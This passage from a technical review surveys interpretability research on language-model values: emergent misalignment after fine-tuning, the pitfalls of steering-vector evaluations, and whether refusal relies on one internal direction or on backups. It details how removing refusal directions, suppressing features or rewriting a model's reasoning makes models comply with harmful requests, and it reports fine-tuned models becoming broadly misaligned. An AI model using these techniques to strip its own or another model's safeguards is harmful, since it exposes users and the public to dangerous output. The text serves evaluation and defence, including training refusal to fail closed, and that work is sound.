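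The directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Nadaf had found that three fine-tuned models moved in nearly the same direction, but all three were trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. The shared direction may therefore be common to models trained on bad advice rather than to misaligned models in general.

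Li and colleagues also dispute the persona explanation. Their fine-tuned models behaved worst on prompts that the starting model represented similarly to the training data. Models that they simply told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern. This is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't just switch on a general evil character. It doesn't rule out a weaker version of the persona explanation, in which fine-tuning uses existing persona directions but activates them more strongly on prompts that resemble the training data.

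Blocking known features during training isn't conclusive either, because further training can produce misalignment by a route the block doesn't cover. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalised a set of features linked to misalignment, but the misalignment returned with longer training. Blocking a larger set suppressed it further.

When retraining seems to repair a model, the result can depend on a superficial feature of the training data, such as the length of the answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated between training a model on risky financial advice and on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and later training on risky advice no longer made it misaligned. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again. They also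 found that sudden turns in the adapter's weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, didn't consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

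## What does a small steering effect show?

A small steering effect shows only that one vector, at one strength, barely changed a model's average score on one set of prompts. The model may be unable to show the value at all, but an evaluator can check at least five other explanations.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The value is near its ceiling | The score is high without steering and falls when the vector is subtracted |
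| The direction is wrong | A different vector for the same value has a large effect |
| The dose is too weak | The effect grows at higher doses while the answers stay coherent |
| Effects on different prompts cancel | Single prompts shift a lot, some up and some down |
| The model recovers | The start of an answer shifts and the rest shifts back, or the effect grows when the evaluator freezes later components |

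Several of these can be true at once. The unsteered score is the cheapest thing to check, and it comes free with the experiment.

### A value near its ceiling

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, steered Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b towards 53 traits, such as empathy and sarcasm. A judge model scored how strongly each answer expressed the trait, from 0 to 100. Nine of the traits concerned how a model carries out tasks, such as being resourceful or ethical. Without steering, both models already scored at least 70 on all nine, and the strongest steering added an average of only 3.8 points in Qwen3-8B and 2.4 in gpt-oss-20b. Qwen3-8B gained an average of 21.4 points on 19 general traits, most of which had much lower scores before steering.

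Sycophancy was among the traits that steering increased most. An evaluator who ranked traits by steering effect would therefore conclude that Qwen3-8B was more sycophantic than ethical, although the unsteered scores show the opposite.

The ceiling may not explain all of this. A trait that starts at 70 can still rise 30 points, far more than the gains Zeng and colleagues measured. They averaged each gain over several layers, which lowers it if the vector works well at only some of them. They steered only upwards, so they didn't test whether steering downwards would lower the high-scoring traits.

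### The wrong direction

Sometimes the usual method produces no steering vector. Zeng and colleagues needed gpt-oss-20b to write evil answers so they could build a vector for "evil", but it refused. They then took a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model and added it to the original. The original then showed the trait, though its written reasoning still contained some refusals. An evaluator who stopped after the failed extraction could have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the trait.

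A vector can also have a much weaker effect on one kind of prompt than on another. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 writing styles and tuned them on short questions. When they used the same vectors on summaries and emails, many styles came through much more weakly. The judge and the scoring scale also changed between the two settings, which may explain some of the gap.

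Studies disagree about whether a vector's training examples can predict whether it will work. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including deception, personality traits and punctuation habits. They found almost no correlation (−0.045) between how well a vector worked and how far the examples with the behaviour were from the examples without it, though they had expected vectors to work better when the distance was greater.

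Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that separation did predict steering success across 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Braun divided the distance between the two groups of examples by their spread:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the groups' average positions along the steering vector, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations. Unlike the distance between the averages, $d'$ depends on how spread out each group is. If the averages are 4 units apart, $d'$ is 4 when each group has a standard deviation of 1, but only 1 when each has a standard deviation of 4 and the groups overlap heavily.

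The two studies also defined success differently. Bas and Novak used the score under steering, so a behaviour the model already showed could score well even if the vector added nothing. Braun used the change in the model's preference per unit of dose, which is closer to what an evaluator needs. The null result is therefore weak evidence that separation doesn't matter. A low $d'$ is a reason to distrust a small steering effect, but a high $d'$ doesn't guarantee that the vector will work.

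### The wrong dose

Bas and Novak found that as steering strength increased, a trait usually grew stronger, peaked, and then weakened. Coherence fell throughout. A small effect at a single strength could therefore mean that the steering was either too weak or too strong.

The steering strength that works can be far outside the model's normal range. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on turning verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B on translating English words into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten worked examples with the answers shuffled, so that they no longer demonstrated the task. They added a steering vector for the task and measured how much more the model favoured the right answer. They scored this gain on a scale where 1 is the gain from copying in the activations of a correctly ordered prompt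 at every later layer.

The steering vectors that worked were far longer than the typical change in activations when the examples were put in the right order, by a factor of 77 in Qwen and 26 in Llama. At full length, their effects were 0.54 in Qwen and 0.82 in Llama. When Shih and colleagues shortened them to the length of that typical change, the effects fell to 0.007 and 0.017. An evaluator who used only the shorter vectors would have found almost no effect, but using longer ones means testing the model in a state it doesn't normally reach.

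### Effects that cancel

Braun's main concern was that steering can move some prompts the wrong way. For each of the 36 behaviours, Braun built a vector from 250 pairs of examples and tested it on 500 other questions with two possible answers. If $m_i$ is the margin, in logits, by which the model favours the target answer on question $i$, then the shift and the share of questions that move the wrong way are

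$$\Delta m_i = m_i^{\text{steered}} - m_i, \qquad \text{wrong-way share} = P(\Delta m_i < 0)$$

Across all behaviours, steering moved about a third of questions the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% for individual behaviours. For the six most steerable behaviours, where the average shift was between 2.1 and 3.2 logits, the share was still between 9.5% and 22.5%. For the six least steerable, it was around half, and some steering vectors had a negative average effect.

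If a vector adds 2 logits on half of the questions and subtracts 2 on the other half, its average effect is zero even though it strongly affects every answer. Half of the shifts go the wrong way in this case, but the same can be true of a vector that does almost nothing, because tiny random shifts go in both directions. The evaluator therefore needs to measure the typical size of the shifts as well as the share that go the wrong way, and should compare both with the results for a random vector of the same length.

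A better vector won't necessarily produce a larger effect. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. The vectors often pointed in very different directions, but none of the seven kinds was clearly best, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one were usually hard to steer with the others. Braun's explanation is that a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents some behaviours. If so, a model could hold a value firmly but represent it along different directions on different prompts, and one vector would have little effect on average.

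### Models that recover

A model can also start to follow the steering and then return to its task. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, and strengthened an internal feature for an unrelated concept while the models answered. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began its answer on probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying positions. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation, even though the steering was still on.

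Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers, and in 3.8% it restarted and improved. The four smaller models did so in less than 1%. None of the models restarted in 7,892 trials without steering.

Much of this self-correction seems to be a reaction to the off-topic text rather than to the steering. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening to continue, it corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for a steered model given the same kind of opening. The off-topic text doesn't explain everything, because after a restart the steered model stayed on topic better than it did when the researchers supplied an on-topic opening of the same length.

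The experiment shows resistance to off-task steering, but doesn't by itself show that any value is redundant. A model can detect that an answer about probability has drifted to body positions, but a dishonest answer can stay on topic, so it might never trigger the same kind of correction. Returning to the question also doesn't require a second source of honesty or any other value.

Visible restarts are also too rare to hide a large effect. If an evaluator counts the share of answers that show the steered behaviour, recovery in 3.8% of answers can lower that share by at most 3.8 percentage points. But the study didn't measure recovery without an explicit restart, so the total recovery rate could be higher. Scoring the beginning and end of each answer separately would help find these other recoveries. Later components could also offset the vector before the model writes anything, as they do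 after some ablations, and freezing those components would test for that.

### Why a large effect can mislead

A large effect doesn't prove that the model holds the value either. If steering raises a model's rate of honesty from 10% to 80%, the model is still honest only 10% of the time without steering.

The effect may also have little to do with the vector's intended meaning. Shih and colleagues compared the past-tense vector in Qwen with vectors of the same length in other directions.

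| Direction added to Qwen | Effect |
|---|---|
| Intended past-tense vector | 0.544 |
| Natural change in activations on the same prompt | 0.612 |
| Average natural change on other past-tense prompts | 0.613 |
| Vector for a different task | 0.665 |
| Random direction | 0.175 |

The uncertainty ranges of the first four overlap, so their order means little. A vector for a different task worked about as well as the intended one. An evaluator who used only a random direction as a control would have compared 0.544 with 0.175 and concluded that the effect was specific to the past-tense vector. In Llama, the intended vector did stand out: its effect was 0.824, and none of the alternatives exceeded 0.085.

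Vectors for related traits can also share a side effect. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested vectors for autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk calibration and deference. All five mainly made the model act more independently and defer less to the user. The persistence vector changed measured persistence by 0.52 standard deviations and measured autonomy by 1.29, so a test that measured only persistence would have missed the larger change.

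Comparing vectors doesn't reliably predict such side effects. According to *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), a vector's similarity to the refusal direction had no positive correlation with its measured effect on refusal. Side effects can also be asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Evaluators therefore have to measure a vector's effects on other behaviours directly.

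### Steering in both directions

Steering both up and down over a range of doses can distinguish a saturated value from an ineffective vector. Suppose each unit of an effective vector changes a model's margin for the honest answer by 2 logits. The table shows the honesty scores for a model that starts with a margin of 4, one that starts at zero, and one that starts at 4 but receives a vector with no effect on honesty.

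| Case | Dose −3 | Dose −1 | No steering | Dose +1 | Dose +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated value | 12% | 88% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| No initial preference | 0% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 100% |
| Ineffective vector | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The saturated value gains at most 2 points from upward steering but loses 86 at the strongest downward dose. Upward steering alone would make it look almost the same as the ineffective vector. A single small downward dose would also understate the difference, because the value loses only 10 points. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, where refusal was near its ceiling but almost disappeared when they projected out its direction.

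Braun's measure of steerability is the slope of the average margin over seven doses from −1.5 to 1.5, so it already uses both directions. Margins have no ceiling at 100%, so a saturated value can still have a steep slope. Margins are easy to measure when the answers are fixed in advance, but much harder when the model writes freely, and the downward doses matter more then.

A fall in a measured value under downward steering needs the same controls as a rise under upward steering. In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) trained an adapter that could push a model towards or away from honesty. In one example run, changing the adapter's setting from −1 to +1 raised the model's log-odds for honest answers from −0.2 to 0.6, but it raised the log-odds for correct maths answers slightly more, from −0.3 to 0.7. The evaluator also needs to repeat the test with separately built vectors, because which direction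 was easier to steer often depended on Clark's random seed. Only 8% of questions showed a consistent asymmetry across seeds.

Even a well-controlled test that steers in both directions can miss redundancy. If a second component can keep a model honest without using the steered direction, the score may stay at 98% at every steering strength, just as it would with an ineffective vector. If the score falls, steering may have overwhelmed two sources of honesty rather than a single one.

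### Does steerability depend on the stage of training?

Clark also reports that steerability varies with the stage of post-training, but the evidence is weak. The test covered seven versions of OLMo-3-7B: the base model and three stages from each of two branches, one trained for chat and safety (Instruct) and one for reasoning (Think). The score, which has a maximum of 100, rises with intended changes of answer on moral dilemmas and falls with unintended ones.

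| Version | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Think | 4.2 | 1.2 | 6.4 |

The base model scored 0, possibly because it didn't follow the instructions. Clark suggests that safety training adds filters that block steering, while reasoning training leaves the model easier to steer. But the largest gap between any two versions is 6.4 points, and Clark's results typically had a standard deviation of 5 to 7 points when only the random seed changed, so the differences between versions could be due to chance.

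Even if the pattern is real, something other than filters could explain it. The score counts answers that switch sides, so a model whose original answers lead by wider margins would switch less often under the same steering. Comparing the margins before and after steering at each stage, over several seeds, would show whether training had made steering shift the margins less or had only widened the starting margins.

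## Is refusal held in one place or in several?

Researchers have studied the internal workings of refusal more than those of any other value. Some results suggest it is held in one place, and others suggest several. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controlled refusal in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Projecting the direction out largely stopped the models from refusing 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including, in one case, a request to list the health benefits of yoga.

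Refusal therefore looks much less redundant than name completion in GPT-2 small, though part of the difference may be that projecting a direction out at every layer allows less self-repair. But if these models had a second way of refusing that didn't use the direction, it should have kept working.

In one of the 2024 tests, Llama-2 models with the refusal direction removed gave harmful answers to between 61% and 80% of requests when they had no system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), but to only 4% to 23% with their default system prompt. The system prompt made little difference to the Qwen models. Llama-2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, which may have provided a second source of refusal, although further analysis suggested that the prompt's content didn't fully explain the gap.

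Many components can also write along the same direction, so finding a refusal direction doesn't locate refusal in one part of the model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, traced the refusal signal in the chat model OLMo-3-7B to many components. The most important attention head supplied 12% of the heads' combined contribution, the top ten supplied 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLP layers wrote 38% of the whole signal. An evaluator who ablated one head at a time might conclude that no component mattered much to refusal, even though removing one direction stopped the model from refusing.

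### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, for example because a question is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for hate speech and for help with crime were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.92. The directions for general safety refusals and for incomplete requests had a similarity of only 0.13.

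They then projected one safety direction out of the model. The table shows how often Gemma still refused when given 47 requests of each kind that it had refused before.

| Kind of request | Still refused |
|---|---|
| Seven kinds involving safety or content rules | 0% to 15% |
| Incomplete requests | 34% |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 45% |
| Questions with no determinate answer | 45% |
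| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 45% |

Removing the safety direction ended more than half of the refusals in the last four rows, so the kinds of refusal overlap, but many refusals remained. An evaluator who tested only harmful requests would have concluded that Gemma had almost stopped refusing. Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B showed a broadly similar pattern, but Joad and colleagues tested those models on requests that Gemma had refused, so the results don't compare each model with its own earlier behaviour.

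Joad and colleagues also report that removing a direction built from all 11 kinds suppresses refusal broadly. Their main table lists it as ending 70% to 87% of refusals, but the appendix shows that these figures belong to other directions, including one built only from safety requests. Removing directions built from equal numbers of each kind ended an average of 35% to 46% of refusals, depending on the model. A more selective mixture averaged 51% to 79%. In Gemma, even the selective mixture ended 96% of refusals based on safety or content rules but only 35% of the others. The different kinds of refusal seem to share a component, but some also have separate support.

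Adding the directions gave much more uniform results. At full strength, each of the 11 made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones. The refusals differed mainly in wording. Some directions produced refusals about harm or the law, while others produced refusals emphasizing that the model wasn't human or didn't understand. Steering alone would have suggested that a single mechanism controls refusal.

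### When removing a direction fails

If removing a direction changes little, the model may have another way to refuse, or the evaluator may have the wrong direction. Joad and colleagues built two directions for Gemma from safety requests in the same dataset. Removing one ended 96% of refusals based on safety or content rules, and removing the other ended 2.5%. Someone who had tried only the second might have concluded that refusal in Gemma was highly redundant.

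The same caution applies to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Reblitz-Richardson tested three directions on harmful requests that had not been used to find them. Removing the first turned only 4% of refusals into coherent compliance, and removing the second changed none. Removing the third ended 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no single direction removes refusal in this model. That may be right, but the evidence covers only three directions, and the Gemma result shows that the outcome of such a test can depend heavily on which direction the evaluator picks.

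Results also differed among models without this kind of written reasoning. Removing one direction cut the refusal rate from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3-7B and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's accuracy at judging right from wrong also fell from 75% to 60%. Removing random directions of the same size left that accuracy at about 75%, so Llama's refusal direction seems to carry information that the model also uses for moral judgement.

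Removing the same direction in different ways can give very different results. Editing OLMo's weights to remove it ended the model's refusals. When Reblitz-Richardson instead projected the direction out of the activations at a single layer, OLMo changed its decision on 50 of 100 harmful requests. It switched from complying to refusing on 33 of these and from refusing to complying on 17, so its refusal rate rose by 16 percentage points. Projecting out random directions changed no decisions.

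### Refusal and written reasoning

When a model reasons in writing, the text it has just written may also support its refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of this text from that of the model's activations in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They took 100 harmful requests that the model refused, steered it away from refusal, and varied what happened to the reasoning.

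| Steering | Reasoning | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Away from refusal | Original | 39% |
| Away from refusal | None | 70% |
| Away from refusal | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| None | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

The original reasoning helped keep the model refusing, since steering worked much better without it. The rewritten reasoning alone reversed 48% of refusals after the researchers turned the steering off.

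Four of these rows give the same four scores as the earlier examples with two components. Steering alone reversed 39 refusals, rewritten reasoning alone reversed 48, and the two together reversed 94. The interaction is 94 − 39 − 48 = 7 points, but this is a net figure and could greatly understate the redundancy. The two single changes reversed between 48 and 87 different refusals, depending on how far they overlapped. If the two together also reversed all of these, then between 7 and 46 other refusals withstood each change alone but not both together. For those requests, either the activations or the reasoning was enough to maintain the refusal.

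Only results for individual requests could narrow that range. The effect of steering also varied by layer, so the scores aren't strictly comparable if the best results came from different layers. The study covers one model, but some related evidence comes from GPT-OSS-20B. When Reblitz-Richardson supplied reasoning that argued for the opposite decision, that model refused all 7 harmless requests tested and complied with 6 of 10 that it had always refused (5 of 10 in a repeat).

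Evaluators should report what happened to the model's reasoning during the test. The same kind of steering on the same model reversed either 39% or 94% of refusals, depending on whether the model could write new reasoning.

### Several representations or several working copies?

Ordinary chat models can also have more than one refusal direction for the same harmful requests. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found several that were independent, meaning that removing one barely changed how strongly the model represented the others. Removing these directions had a clearly larger effect on refusal than a random intervention, though the effect was smaller for directions found later in the search.

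Coalson and Hong (2026) argue in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that refusal usually has no backups. If a model's refusal directions were backups for one another, removing any one of them should change little. But when Coalson and Hong removed one direction at a time from Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Gemma2-2B and Gemma2-9B, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from at most 2.5% to between 44% and 93%.

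A model can have two refusal directions and no backup. Suppose it refuses whenever its total refusal signal reaches 10, and a harmful request produces a signal of 6 along each direction. The total is 12, so the model refuses. Removing either direction leaves 6, and the model complies. Yet adding 10 along either one makes the model refuse a harmless request. Each direction can trigger refusal, but the model needs both to refuse a harmful request.

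Now suppose each direction supplies 12. Removing either one leaves 12, which is enough for the model to still refuse. Only in this second case are the directions working copies of each other. Removing them one at a time distinguishes the two cases, while adding them one at a time gives the same result in both.

Coalson and Hong's result is strong evidence against full backups in these four models, but it doesn't rule out partial ones. In Gemma2-9B, between 40% and 56% of harmful requests still got no harmful answer after a direction was removed. Some of those responses may have been refusals, and others evasive or useless. Smaller backups may also exist. Joad and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Prakash and colleagues, which found refusal features that stay dormant until others are suppressed.

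### Building redundancy in

Engineers say that a system fails closed if a partial failure makes it deny requests, and fails open if a partial failure lets them through. Coalson and Hong argue that refusal in current models fails open, and they designed a training method to change this. Each round has three steps. They find a direction that the model currently needs in order to refuse, block it along with every direction found in earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. After $k$ rounds, the training loss is

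$$-\log P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmful request},\ r_1,\dots,r_k \text{ blocked}) + \lambda D$$

where $D$ measures how far the model's answers to harmless requests have moved from the original model's, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. The second term discourages the model from simply refusing everything. Coalson and Hong ran ten rounds. The blocks are there only during training, so the finished model has all its directions available.

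The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer after the researchers removed one of two directions. They found the first by averaging activations and the second by optimisation, and removed them in separate tests.

| Model | Original, averaged | Original, optimised | Trained, averaged | Trained, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 66.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Llama3-8B | 92% | 93% | 0% | 17% |
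| Gemma2-2B | 91% | 93% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Gemma2-9B | 60% | 44% | 0% | 0% |

In the trained models, single ablation therefore gives the misleading null result expected from redundancy. Joint ablation was more informative. Coalson and Hong compared their main version of Llama3-8B with a comparison version trained the same way, except that each round blocked only the newest direction. In both versions, five of the ten directions could trigger refusal when added alone, cutting compliance with harmless requests below 80%. But when the researchers removed all ten together, harmful answers rose from 0% to 1% in the main version and from 0% to 97% in the comparison version, so only the main version could still refuse without those directions.

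The 1% should be read with caution because, in every training round, the model was trained to refuse with all the directions found so far blocked. The last five directions were also barely active on harmful requests, so removing them may have changed little. Coalson and Hong don't know exactly what kept the model refusing, but they suggest that part of the mechanism may not be a direction at all. Removing the one optimised direction in the table led to 17% harmful answers, more than removing all ten training directions together. A model that still refuses after every known direction is removed may therefore answer harmful requests when an undiscovered one is removed.

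A model can also seem redundant because it refuses almost everything. Another defence that Coalson and Hong tested kept Llama3-8B's harmful answers to 13.5% or less after one direction was removed. But that model complied with only 18% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 92% for Coalson and Hong's own version and 98% for the original model. They tested only models that don't reason in writing before they answer, so their method may work differently where written reasoning also supports refusal.

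### From refusal to deflection

A model can stop saying "I cannot" without starting to help. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, asked Gemma-2-9B about its hidden instructions and suppressed 250 internal features linked to refusing such questions. A refusal score based on stock phrases fell from 100% to 35%. A language model acting as judge sorted the same kind of answers into finer categories.

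| Request and condition | Formal refusal | Deflection | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions, before | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Hidden instructions, after | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Harmful request, before | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful request, after | 70% | 5% | 25% |

After the ablation, formal refusals to questions about hidden instructions fell by 25 points, but deflections, such as changing the subject, rose by 15. Only 10% of answers neither refused nor deflected, so the phrase-based score overstated the loss several times over. It had counted deflections as refusals before the ablation but seems to have missed many of them afterwards, probably because the wording had changed.

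For harmful requests, the researchers suppressed a different set of 250 features. Formal refusals fell by 30 points, and most of that loss was real, because 25 of those points went to answers that neither refused nor deflected. When they repeated the ablation at a later layer, formal refusals fell by 25 points, but 15 of those went to deflection. Some answers replaced "I cannot provide instructions" with a warning that the request was dangerous. There were only 20 requests of each type, so each 5 points in the table is a single answer and the exact shares are uncertain.

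Khindkar and Povarova also found that directions affect how a model refuses. When they added a direction for harmful content while the model responded to questions about its instructions, it still refused more than 80% of the time, but words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Removing a direction could likewise change the wording of a refusal without changing the decision.

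Matching stock phrases can be a poor way to detect refusals, even in an unmodified model. Joad and colleagues found that phrase matching agreed with human judgement on 90% of the answers on which their annotators agreed. In the reasoning model that Yang and colleagues studied, phrase matching detected only 36% of the refusals in a hand-labelled set. Arditi and colleagues dealt with part of this problem in 2024 by scoring harmful content separately from refusal phrases. With both scores, an evaluator can distinguish a model that has started giving harmful answers from one that has only stopped using refusal phrases.

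## How can a second copy of a behaviour be found?

A second copy of a behaviour is easiest to find after the first is removed, because the model then depends on the second. But it is hard to know what to remove, since even a small model has too many combinations of components to test every one.

In July 2026, Gong and colleagues introduced conditional co-ablation, which needs only two tests per candidate. The evaluator starts with a primary set, meaning components already known to matter for the behaviour, and then takes four steps:

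1. Remove each other component by itself and record how far the model's logits move.
2. Remove the whole primary set and record the new logits.
3. With the primary set still off, remove each other component in turn and record how far the logits move from those in step 2.
4. Rank the components by how much their effect grew between step 1 and step 3.

For a component $u$ and a primary set $S$, the score is

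$$\text{growth}(u) = E(z_S - z_{S \cup u}) - E(z_0 - z_u)$$

Here $z_0$ stands for the intact model's logits, and the other subscripts show what is missing. $E$ measures the size of the logit changes by their variance across all possible next tokens, averaged over prompts. The variance gives more weight to tokens to which the intact model assigns higher probability.

Suppose a model can give only two answers, and it gives the honest one with probability 0.9. If removing a component lowers the honest answer's lead over the other by $d$ logits, then $E$ is 0.9 × 0.1 × $d^2$, or $0.09d^2$.

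| Component | Margin lost with primary set on | Margin lost with primary set off | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0.2 | 2 | 0.36 |
| Important in both cases | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Counterweight | −2 | 0 | −0.36 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column alone doesn't distinguish the backup from the component that was important all along. Subtracting the earlier effect separates them and ranks the counterweight lowest. But because $E$ squares the changes, a component that started to oppose honesty once the primary set was off would score as high as a backup. The evaluator still has to check that the behaviour falls when the primary set and the candidate component are both off.

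### Two proofs

Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component on any score that measures each component separately in the intact model. Real backups often do a little even in the intact model, so other methods have something to detect.

They also prove that the change in a component's effect is the sum of all its interactions with the primary set, including those among three or more components. For example, if there are three copies, each sufficient on its own, testing every pair finds no interaction. If the primary set contains two of the copies, removing the third as well destroys the behaviour, so the method finds it. But if the primary set contains only one, either of the other two can still produce the behaviour when the other is removed, so the method finds neither.

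### The test on known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, using the three name movers as the primary set. They ranked the other 141 heads and measured how well the ranking picked out the eight known backups. They used ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5.

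Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. The best standard importance score from the intact model, a gradient-based estimate, reached 0.665, and ordinary single ablation reached 0.603. Another measurement on the intact model, which ranked heads by how closely their activity rose and fell with that of the name movers, scored 0.93. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the ranking compares heads with one another instead of measuring each separately.

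Despite a score of 0.941, the ranking placed only four of the eight backups in the top eight. On average, about eight of the 133 other heads ranked above each backup.

The ranking depended on removing the right heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in how much their removal hurt task performance, and in how far it moved the model's output. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the method scored 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The method therefore doesn't just find heads that matter in any damaged model.

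They then removed the name movers and froze the method's top eight heads. This lowered the margin by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 for the eight known backups and 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random results varied widely. The top eight heads therefore did some of the compensating. They needn't all be backups, though. A counterweight would have stopped opposing the answer if it hadn't been frozen, so freezing one also lowers the margin.

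The evidence from other settings is weaker. Gong and colleagues tried four mechanisms with three kinds of prompt each, and compared each head's growth score with how much that head helped the model compensate. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 held-out cases, but it averaged only 0.12.

In eight other models, they studied how the model continues a random sequence it has already seen once. Removing four main heads plus ten chosen by the method did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing the four plus ten random heads. But in three models, the damage was even greater when the ten heads were chosen by ordinary single ablation.

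The method's main requirement is that the evaluator already knows the primary set. Leaving heads out did little harm on name completion, where a set with only one name mover still scored 0.94. Adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers did more harm, lowering the score to 0.74. Researchers had already mapped the name-completion circuit in detail, but an evaluator studying honesty will rarely have such a map.

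A full scan took only about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for Llama-3.1-8B on a single GPU. These scans scored just one next token per prompt, so scoring honesty over whole answers would take much longer.

### Searching in rounds

In iterative ablation, the evaluator searches for components that matter, silences them, and searches again in the altered model. This can be done without already knowing the primary set. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the method in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* to look for neurons behind refusal in ten vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

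For each model, they found the roughly 2,000 neurons whose activity differed most between harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. They set each of the top 500 in turn to its average activity on harmless requests. A neuron passed if this reduced the probability of a refusal's opening words clearly more than the same change to 300 control neurons did. They then held every passing neuron at its average for harmless requests and repeated the whole search. They ran up to three rounds, and would stop early if the model refused fewer than 20 of the harmful requests.

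The table shows how many neurons each round found in four of the models.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76 | 22 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 50 | 55 | 25 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64 | 29 | 30 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 40 | 1 | 10 |

Across the ten models, the first round found between 38% and 78% of the final total, so a single search would have missed many neurons. It is also hard to know when to stop searching, because the number of neurons found doesn't fall steadily from round to round. In GLM, a round that found one neuron came before a round that found ten. In Gemma, the third round found about as many as the second.

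Li and colleagues describe the neurons found in later rounds as backups that self-repair had hidden. Some may be, but each round tested only 500 candidates, so others may have been missed at first because the first round didn't test them. They also report the fall in refusal only for all rounds together, so we don't know how much the later neurons contributed.

Silencing all the neurons found in the search lowered refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points on requests like those used in the search, and by 2 to 21 points on a different set. Much of the support for refusal can remain after three rounds. In Qwen3.5-9B, silencing 100 neurons lowered refusal of direct harmful requests only from 98% to 90%. Some of the neurons also seem to control the wording of refusals. On one set of requests to that model, a score based on stock phrases fell about 11 times as far as a judge model's count of refusals,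 probably because the search had targeted a refusal's opening words.

Each confirmed neuron affects refusal in a model where the earlier ones are already silenced, which a single search can't show. Each round took about 200,000 short runs because it tested 800 neurons on 250 requests each. The method fails if either of two copies is fully sufficient on its own, because the first round finds neither and leaves nothing to silence before the second. It works better when one copy is stronger and removing it exposes the weaker one.

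### Greedy search over groups

A greedy search builds a group one component at a time. At each step, it adds the component that does the most damage when removed along with the group so far. In GPT-2 small, building a group of 11 heads this way takes 1,529 tests, compared with 284 for conditional co-ablation.

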